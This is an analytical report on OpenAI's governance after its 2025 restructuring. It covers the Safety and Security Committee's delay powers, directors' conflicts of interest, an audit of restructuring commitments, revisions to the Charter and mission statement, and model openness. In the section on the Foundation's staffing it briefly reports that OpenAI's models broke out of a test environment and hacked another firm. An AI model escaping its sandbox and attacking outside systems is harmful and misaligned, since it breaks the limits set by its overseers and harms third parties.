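The most unusual term in the memorandum requires the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". Directors of an ordinary PBC balance the mission against profit. If a model's release counted as a safety or security issue, a director who voted to release it early because a competitor was gaining customers would have broken the rule.

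The memorandum doesn't define that phrase, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does. The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings.

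A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The contract is not public, and the memorandum describes the right only as consistent with the practice before the recapitalization. For the committee's other powers, the memorandum refers to a board resolution of September 2024, which is also unpublished. On the six questions, the approval right is clear about who owes it and to whom, but very unclear about which acts require approval. The California Attorney General's office must receive a copy of the contract, so at least one outsider can check which acts it covers.

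### Two delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in an audit of OpenAI's first year under the new structure and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee acted.

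The sworn testimony describes something a committee without real power would not do. It also answers part of a complaint that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported when the deal closed. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. His claim was already slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board had at least tried in 2023, and the delay of two models makes it harder to defend.

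Kolter did not give the details needed to judge how much the delays prove. A week's wait for a missing test result would be routine, but holding back a finished flagship model for a month while a competitor launched would cost the company a lot of money. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for anything painful. The SSC is also older than the new structure, so one or both delays may have come before October 2025.

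Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His answer is defensible because the question was about research, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not mention the one job that the attorneys general had fought to keep with the Foundation.

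Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and had no chief executive that September. The SSC, which supervises the company, is made up of part-time directors. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to it.

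The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff and resources the Foundation reasonably requires. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC has no staff, either the Foundation has not asked for any or the company has failed to provide them as required. The first seems more likely. Even if the Foundation did ask, employees borrowed from the company would be of limited use to the SSC, because their careers would depend on the company they were checking.

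### Directors with two jobs

When the audit appeared in early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. These nine had to put the mission first as Foundation directors but balance it against shareholders' interests as company directors, except on safety and security. As Foundation directors, they would also decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board.

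The memorandum deals with this by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give the training, so a company employee helps teach the company's overseers what their duties are.

OpenAI had also agreed to add a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, and on September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human intentions, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit laboratory in the same field. He has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he is probably as well qualified to question OpenAI's safety staff as anyone the Foundation could have found. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre,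 where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's oddly worded version requires that "at least one current NFP director", apart from the SSC's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this means one of the directors in office in October 2025 should have given up a seat on the company's board, but Christiano was new. Nobody seems to have objected. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the deal, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum, though it dismisses the timing as public relations.

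Christiano and Kolter can ask awkward questions, but the two of them cannot win a vote on their own. The nonprofit's board now has eleven members, so removing a director of the company would take six votes, assuming a simple majority. At least four of those votes would have to come from people who serve with that director on the company's board.

Many of those people also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine directors on both boards:

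| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Holds investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
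| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

Ties to suppliers are more worrying than ties to customers. Suppliers earn more when OpenAI builds faster, while a bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff has little to gain from a rushed release. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on trial documents to describe a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. It puts Altman's stake in Helion, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity, at about $1.7 billion. None of this shows that a director steered a decision, but it does mean that the words "any other interest" in the rule on safety cover interests that exist in practice.

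OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent. Eight of the nine are independent by the loosest definition, which rules out only executives, since Altman is the only executive. If any tie in the table disqualifies a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are independent. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgement, so the promise is nearly impossible to break.

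### OpenAI's defence of the structure

Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". On paper, he has a case. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's and Google's are under no known rule that forbids them to consider money when a model might be dangerous. OpenAI also answers to two state officials on these terms. Jennings, who hired her own lawyers and financial advisers for the review, said she was pleased with a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

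Anthropic's arrangement is stronger in one respect, because its trustees are not also directors of the company they oversee. OpenAI could fairly reply that directors who attend the company's meetings know what is going on, while a separate board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. Overlap is also less of a change than it looks, since before 2025 a single board ran the charity and, through it, the business. However, nine of today's directors have two overriding duties instead of the one that board had.

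### An audit of twenty conditions

The restructuring agreements consist of about twenty commitments that the two attorneys general each obtained from OpenAI, in slightly different words. In its September audit, the coalition Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty of them. It found five compliant, eight presumed compliant, one partially compliant, three potentially noncompliant and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. The coalition considers the whole restructuring a loss for the public, but its ratings were if anything generous, because it presumed OpenAI compliant on eight commitments about which it had almost no information.

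Four of the five compliant ratings concern OpenAI's location or formal arrangements. Its headquarters are in San Francisco, the Foundation holds its Class N stock, the mission is unchanged, and the company still publishes its 2018 Charter. Only the fifth rating, on the SSC's power to halt releases, rests on evidence that someone used a power.

The eight presumptions cover a good deal of what control consists of:

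| Condition | What the audit had to go on | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public | No announced change in governance | The Foundation, from its minutes |
| The Foundation keeps charitable assets in California | Nothing to the contrary | California's charity regulators |
| The company gets written consent for the six listed actions | No public sign of a breach | The Foundation, by publishing any consents |
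| The SSC has a contractual approval right | The committee exists, but the contract is secret | The California Attorney General, who must receive a copy |
| The SSC's chair can observe the company's meetings | Kolter is still the chair | Kolter |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing | Either attorney general |
| The Foundation gives notice before major changes | No known change that required it | Either attorney general |
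| Directors on both boards take annual training | Nothing | OpenAI |

"Presumed" covers two situations here. The duties to seek consent and give notice may never have arisen, in which case OpenAI had nothing to comply with. The meetings, the training and Kolter's attendance should all have happened by now, so OpenAI has either met those duties or failed to. State officials could settle four of the eight rows from their own files, so the public lacks these answers partly because the states choose not to share them. A short annual letter from California's attorney general would fix that.

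The three potentially noncompliant ratings are for the rule on safety, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. The safety rating is the most serious and the hardest to prove. Not For Private Gain infers from the Hugging Face hack and other incidents that the company may not be putting safety first. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company resumed its cyber tests three days after a server crash in July. This looks like bad judgement, but the rule concerns what directors may consider, and careless engineering doesn't show that any director considered the share price. Proving a breach would require meeting minutes, emails or testimony that connected a decision to money.

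OpenAI has added protections for teenagers, but Florida is suing the company, alleging that the protections are inadequate. OpenAI has not confirmed that it has set up the three committees of independent directors it promised.

With Christiano's appointment, six of the twenty conditions have public evidence behind them. Of the two that were pending, only the annual report remains. This count gives a baseline, but it weights staying in California the same as putting safety before profit.

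### The missing mission report

OpenAI Group must publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate its progress towards the mission. Counting from the recapitalization, the first was due around October 28, 2026. No such report appears to be public as of early December. OpenAI might have released one quietly, but a report that readers can't find would probably not count as fully public. OpenAI might also argue that it isn't late. The memorandum sets an interval but no starting date, and a company could reasonably wait for the end of its financial year.

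An overdue report would be a small breach in itself, but the report could disclose much of what outsiders cannot check about the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including how it interprets "safety and security", when the SSC has used its authority, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned of incidents. The coalition also wants to know how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a responsible project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The memorandum requires none of this detail, so a promotional account of ChatGPT's benefits might satisfy its wording.

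The *Public Benefit Report* (2026) from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic assesses Anthropic against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, and the foreword dwells on successes, such as Claude's help with an Ebola outbreak. But the report closes with a commentary from the company's overseers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A comparable statement from Kolter's committee, naming the models it delayed and explaining why, would be more useful than most of the twenty conditions.

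### The Foundation's assets and grants

The Foundation discloses more about its philanthropy. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported on December 1 that a tax filing valued the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The total consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million and is now the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

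The stake has almost certainly grown in value since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's portion fell to 22.3% but was worth about $190 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. The pace then picked up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, adds that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. A private foundation of this size would have to distribute about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, which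 excuses some of the delay. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning defences against AI's risks, but didn't say when the Foundation would spend it. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take until about 2050.

Not For Private Gain approves of the Foundation's causes and of early hires such as Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme. It is more wary of grants that might save the company money. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, but they appear to have paid from their businesses.

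The size of the endowment also affects control. Taylor defends the new structure by arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have to spend on its mission. This is true, but it also means that the Foundation loses money if caution lowers the company's value. If the SSC halted a major release and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would be more than $8 billion poorer, about 200 times what it gave away in 2025. The rule on safety seems to forbid directors to weigh that loss, because the Foundation is a stockholder too. But a director could sincerely believe that spending $8 billion on medical research is the mission, and the memorandum does not clearly settle whether the director could weigh the loss for that reason.

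### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N powers last as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, and investors may accept them, as they accepted Anthropic's terms. But companies preparing to list often rewrite their certificates of incorporation and rearrange their share classes, and several such changes would need the Foundation's written consent. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any consent it gives, and on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will survive.

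Other shareholders' power to remove directors would probably grow. The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares or the Foundation sells some of its own to pay for grants. At 26%, the Foundation could be outvoted only if 90% of the other votes went against it, but at 10%, about 74% would be enough. Spending the endowment faster, as critics urge, would therefore weaken the Foundation's protection against investors unless the listing changed the removal rule. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, which could have the same effect if OpenAI's contribution came out of the Foundation's holding.

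Like Anthropic, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, because one holder appoints its whole board. But OpenAI would have less freedom than Anthropic over its committees, because it has promised California that only independent directors will sit on its nominating committee.

A listing would also reveal some of the missing evidence. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its certificate of incorporation, its significant dealings with its own directors, and which directors it considers independent. Securities law punishes false statements in these disclosures, whereas OpenAI largely decides for itself what goes into a mission report.

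## Compare stated principles with earlier versions

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, so the strength of that rule depends on how the mission is worded. OpenAI has worded its mission several ways since 2015 and has published more than one set of principles for pursuing it. A reader who looks only at the newest text will miss promises the company made earlier.

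To compare versions, a reader collects the dated texts, marks each sentence as a duty, an intention or a belief, lists what the developer has added, weakened or dropped, and checks whether the older text still binds. People tend to skip the last step, but a new statement doesn't cancel an old one unless the developer withdraws the old one.

OpenAI has published several statements of its principles. Its Charter appeared in April 2018, and Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* on April 26, 2026. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists five other "core principles", and *Built for broad benefit* opens with a "first commitment" to build AI in service of humanity. The Charter and Altman's post are the best pair to compare because OpenAI presents each as the principles behind its whole mission.

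### Counting the duties

A sentence counts as a duty if it commits OpenAI to doing or avoiding something. It counts as an intention if it only names an aim or an attempt, such as the Charter's "we'll strive to lead" in certain areas. All other sentences, including forecasts and descriptions, count as beliefs. A sentence that only spells out the duty before it doesn't count again. A general assurance that names no act, such as Altman's closing promise to do "our part to make the future better", doesn't count either.

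By this rule, seven of the Charter's 18 sentences state duties, compared with five of the 45 in Altman's post. These numbers depend on some judgement calls. In six sentences, Altman writes about what "we" need to do, such as ensuring that democratic processes settle key decisions about AI. Counting those as duties would roughly double his total, but a larger share of the Charter's sentences would still state duties.

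| Duty in the 2018 Charter | Closest match in the 2026 post | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Resist the concentration of power; build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm | Kept, as two duties |
| A primary fiduciary duty to humanity | None | Dropped |
| Minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | None | Dropped |
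| Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and get others to adopt it | A need to "continue to do great work on technical alignment" | Weakened |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | An expectation of sometimes having to work with "other AGI efforts" | Weakened |
| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks | Kept |
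| Provide public goods | Make significant use of the OpenAI Foundation's resources against those risks | Narrowed |
| None | Be transparent about when, how and why the principles change | Added |

The five new principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Universal prosperity contains no duty. Altman uses it mainly to explain why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which supports the claim in The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* that the principles also serve to justify business decisions. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from the safety of AGI towards power and economics, which is a fair summary of the tone. More specifically, the table shows that most of the duties OpenAI dropped or weakened could cost it money.

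### The promise to stop and assist

In the Charter's best-known promise, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival that shares its values, takes safety seriously and gets close to AGI "before we do". OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

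Few companies have made such an expensive promise. It also does fairly well on the six questions, because it makes clear who must act, what they must do and roughly when. It is weak on evidence, because OpenAI judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI.

The words "before we do" are more of a problem, because they don't clearly cover two laboratories that are about equally close to AGI, which is the kind of race OpenAI said it feared. If OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 60%, the rival has passed the suggested trigger, but OpenAI can reply that it is ahead, so the commitment doesn't apply.

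By September 2026 this was a practical question. Altman had said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI, according to the Not For Private Gain (2026) audit. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking AGI's arrival around the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could therefore argue that nobody would reach AGI before it did.

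OpenAI could also argue that no rival qualifies for help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". If they are right, OpenAI could say that no other developer is careful enough to deserve its help, and keep racing without breaking the letter of its promise.

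Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. That is a kind of assistance, but the Charter also calls for OpenAI to stop competing, which it hasn't done.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded from Altman's post that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safer project. The post does omit that promise, but Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September, with the promise included. OpenAI has never announced that it withdrew the promise. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, the company cited the promise and its cap on investors' returns as ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap is now gone, so that alignment depends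 more on the promise.

### The duty to humanity and the line on publishing

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" was a reasonable sentence for a nonprofit to write in 2018. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, and a charity's directors owe one to its purpose. The wording is the same today, but the organization that "our" refers to has changed. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors still owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general as their representative.

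The company's directors have no such duty to put humanity first, except on safety and security. The Charter's sentence is now true of the Foundation but at best partly true of the company that publishes it. Dropping the sentence from the 2026 post may have made OpenAI's principles more accurate, though Altman doesn't give that as a reason.

OpenAI was more open about its change on publishing. In 2015 it encouraged its researchers to publish, and in the Charter it said that it still published most of its AI research. But it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This is a forecast, so OpenAI cannot break it, but it did at least warn people of the change and give a reason that outsiders can check.

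Readers can check whether OpenAI withholds research for safety or for some other purpose. The technical report it released with GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, architecture and training data, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Competition wasn't among the reasons OpenAI gave in 2018 for withholding research. Altman's 2026 post doesn't mention publishing research.

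### Whether the Charter still binds

Before the restructuring, the Charter had contractual force. According to the text that Not For Private Gain quotes, the operating agreement put both OpenAI's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The company that agreement governed no longer exists in the same form.

The restructuring agreements now partly serve the same purpose, and an attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the two states worded the concession differently. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's announcement describes the company as "using the principles" as part of its mission. A company that published the Charter but ignored it could reasonably argue that it had complied with California's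 wording, but would struggle to argue that it had complied with Delaware's.

Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as requiring the company to adopt the Charter, and treats this as a new commitment to stop and assist. This is the better reading, since it would be strange for two states to negotiate only for the Charter to be posted online. The coalition concedes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

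It is also unclear who can change the Charter. The rules on consent and notice protect the mission's wording but don't mention the Charter. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't attach a copy. California could argue that it bargained for the October 2025 text, while OpenAI could argue that it agreed to publish whatever version is current.

So the Charter still matters, but more as a commitment to two state officials than as a rule a court would readily apply to a product launch.

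### Testing the promise of transparency

Altman's post adds only one new duty, and it is a good one. He writes that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The post itself is the obvious first place to test that commitment.

Its date shows when the principles changed. Altman doesn't say how they differ from the Charter, which he never mentions. He says more about why they changed. He recalls that OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2 proved "misplaced", but that the episode led the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from each one. He also acknowledges that OpenAI is now a much larger force in the world. These points explain a general attitude towards risk, but not why the fiduciary duty, the rule on conflicts of interest or the stop-and-assist promise is missing.

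OpenAI has two possible defences. The promise might cover only later changes, in which case the post couldn't break it. Or the Charter might remain in force alongside the new principles, in which case there is no change to explain. But then OpenAI would still be bound by everything in the Charter, and it could say so in one sentence of its first mission report.

Later texts have made the position harder to follow. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that restated the five principles but left out the promise of transparency. The omission probably means nothing, because each principle got only a line or so.

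OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman on November 30, is more important because it proposes a limit on capability, which neither the Charter nor the April post did. It starts from a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control, and it sets out two principles for the industry (quoted in Downes, 2026). The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. The second is a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. In the Charter, OpenAI had insisted that it must be "on the cutting edge".

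Both new principles are beliefs by the rule used above, because they describe what there "should be" and not what OpenAI will do. The post comes closest to a duty where Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Downes takes all of this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves can still restrain a developer as long as someone else decides when it moves.

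### The word "safely" in the tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission each year in a public tax filing. In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission statement no longer included the word "safely". Press accounts of this change show why it is worth checking the filings themselves. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier filing had contained the word, but among the filings she reprints, only those for 2022 and 2023 do. The reprinted filings also show six versions of the statement, which means it changed five times, not the six in her title.

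Willison (2026) compared the versions properly in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He copied each year's statement into software that programmers use to track revisions, which shows every edit as an addition or a deletion. He found the same five changes.

The last change, in the 2024 filing, removed language that OpenAI had used since 2016 about building or helping to build "safe AI technology" and being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing's one-sentence mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

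That sentence was already in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, though, as its statement of the mission. A tax filing only summarises the mission. The tax authority can use the summary to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption, as Willison points out, but the legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. California's memorandum kept the certificate's wording in place, and Not For Private Gain has found no public change to it since. Delaware describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI says its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

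Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and argued in Claims Journal that it signalled OpenAI was prioritizing profits over safety. The filing isn't enough evidence for that, because the legal mission stayed the same. His better argument is that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither mission explicitly mentions it.

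The rule on safety makes this more serious than it looks. A director who read the mission as spreading AGI's benefits as quickly as possible could vote for a risky release without breaking that rule. Delaware's description makes that reading hard to defend, but the sentence directors have to apply would be better if it included the word "safe".

### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's revision of its principles was clearer and more drastic. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published them in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. They set out seven objectives and listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. These were real duties, and an outsider with a copy of a contract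 could have checked whether Google was keeping them.

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. It promised instead to use appropriate human oversight and due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. This replaced a ban with Google's own judgment of benefits and risks, so a weapons contract that clearly broke the old principles could pass under the new ones.

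In a blog post explaining the revision, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. This is a real, if debatable, reason for doing more military work, but it does little to explain why the company also removed the limit on surveillance.

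Google gave up more than OpenAI has, but it made its position clearer. It replaced its old list of principles and added a note to the 2018 announcement directing readers to the new version. OpenAI published new principles that omit some of its old promises, but it left those promises online. A Google employee who objects to a weapons project therefore knows that the 2018 pledge no longer helps. An OpenAI employee who wants the company to assist a rival can still cite the Charter, and may be able to complain to two attorneys general, but cannot be sure that the company's leaders feel bound by it.

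### Whether principles should change at all

OpenAI defends revising its principles by arguing that nobody can foresee how AI will develop. GPT-2 is a fair example, because the company formed a view about its danger, watched what happened and changed its mind. The stop-and-assist promise may also be outdated. OpenAI wrote it with a single leading project in mind, so it offers little guidance when several companies are close together. An agreement among them to stop competing might break competition law. A developer that could never revise its principles would probably write vaguer ones.

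The case against such changes is that a promise is most useful when keeping it has become inconvenient. OpenAI wrote that the Charter would guide it "throughout" AGI's development, and it made the stop-and-assist promise specifically for the late stage. If OpenAI can drop the promise when that stage arrives, the promise never restrained it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under its principle of adaptability. A reader could fairly ask how binding that leaves the other four principles.

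Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of change. Asking what the developer learned between the two versions helps to tell them apart. OpenAI learned from GPT-2 that a particular fear was exaggerated, which is a good reason to relax a precaution. No discovery about AI since 2018 makes conflicts of interest less harmful, and OpenAI's directors now have more of them. The change Google's executives could point to was mostly in the demand for military AI, and the weapons pledge was meant to make Google refuse such work when it was offered.

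## Measure how open a released model is

A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Google could withdraw its pledge on weapons by editing a web page. But promises to release "open" models are hard to judge, because developers use the word both for models that come with everything needed to rebuild them and for models that come as a huge file of numbers with a restrictive licence. It is therefore better to list what the developer released, and on what terms, before drawing conclusions from the label.

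### What a developer can release

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately and adapt it with further training |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Get the weights working without guessing how the developer ran them |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat or change the process |
| Training data | Look for bias, copied text or leaked test questions, and retrain from scratch |
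| A description of the data | Judge what kind of material went in, and try to assemble something similar |
| Documentation, such as a technical report | Learn the design, the test results and the known weaknesses |
| A licence | Use, change and share the rest without risking a lawsuit |

The weights are enough for a business that only wants to run a model on its own machines, but they are much less useful for understanding the model. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of how open AI models are, call weights "the most inscrutable component" because a person can learn almost nothing about why a model behaves as it does by reading billions of numbers.

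A model's size also affects who can run it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, so Meta's suggested home set-up is two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory apiece.

The licence is the part people most often skip. Gabriel Toscano, a graduate student at Duke, collected data on about 20,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), he found that nearly 60% of the models labelled open had no licence, so users can't be sure what they may do with them.

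Some large developers write their own licences, which often begin with generous language and then add restrictions. Toscano's examples include a licence for Alibaba's Qwen models that restricts products with more than 100 million active users, and a clause in Meta's Llama 4 licence against use in the European Union. Licences for DeepSeek's models and xAI's Grok refer to "acceptable use" policies, often on a separate web page. The developer can change that page later, so the rules may change after a company has built a product on the model.

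### Two definitions of open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of "open source", has separate definitions for software and AI.

The software definition dates from 1998 and has ten points. Among other things, it requires source code and free redistribution, and forbids discrimination against particular people or fields of work. The OSI uses it to decide which licences to approve. Two of the best-known approved licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone use, change and sell the licensed work.

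The AI definition dates from October 2024. It calls a system open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also provide what people need to exercise those freedoms:

- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

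A model can therefore have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and still not be open source AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are released under Apache 2.0 but without the training code or a full account of the data, so they don't meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in one set of usage figures have approved licences, and warns that this doesn't make them open source AI.

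Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the two definitions easy to confuse. It finds that open releases lack the "data recipe" that the OSI's AI definition requires, but beside that finding it prints the ten points of the software definition, none of which mentions training data.

Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative tried out its definition of open source AI on existing models. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the Initiative, lists five that passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and T5 from Google. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

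Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) add IBM's Granite to the models that don't comply. Granite falls short because IBM doesn't publish the code, although it does publish detailed documentation of the model's training.

The OSI says these results are not certifications and that it won't review individual AI systems. So a developer that misuses the term may face criticism, but no official body checks how the term is used.

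### Whether open source AI requires the data itself

The most disputed part of the Open Source Initiative's AI definition lets developers describe some of their training data instead of releasing it. The Initiative sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. They must say where to find both public data that may disappear and data that others can obtain or buy. They must describe unshareable data, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

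The definition is less strict than this explanation. It requires a complete description of the data and a list of what outsiders can obtain, but it doesn't expressly require developers to release the data they could legally share.

Critics argue that nobody can independently reproduce a model without its training data, so a model released without it isn't open source. The OSI answers that training data isn't equivalent to source code. Its volunteers concluded that people who want to modify a model need the training and data-processing code more than the data.

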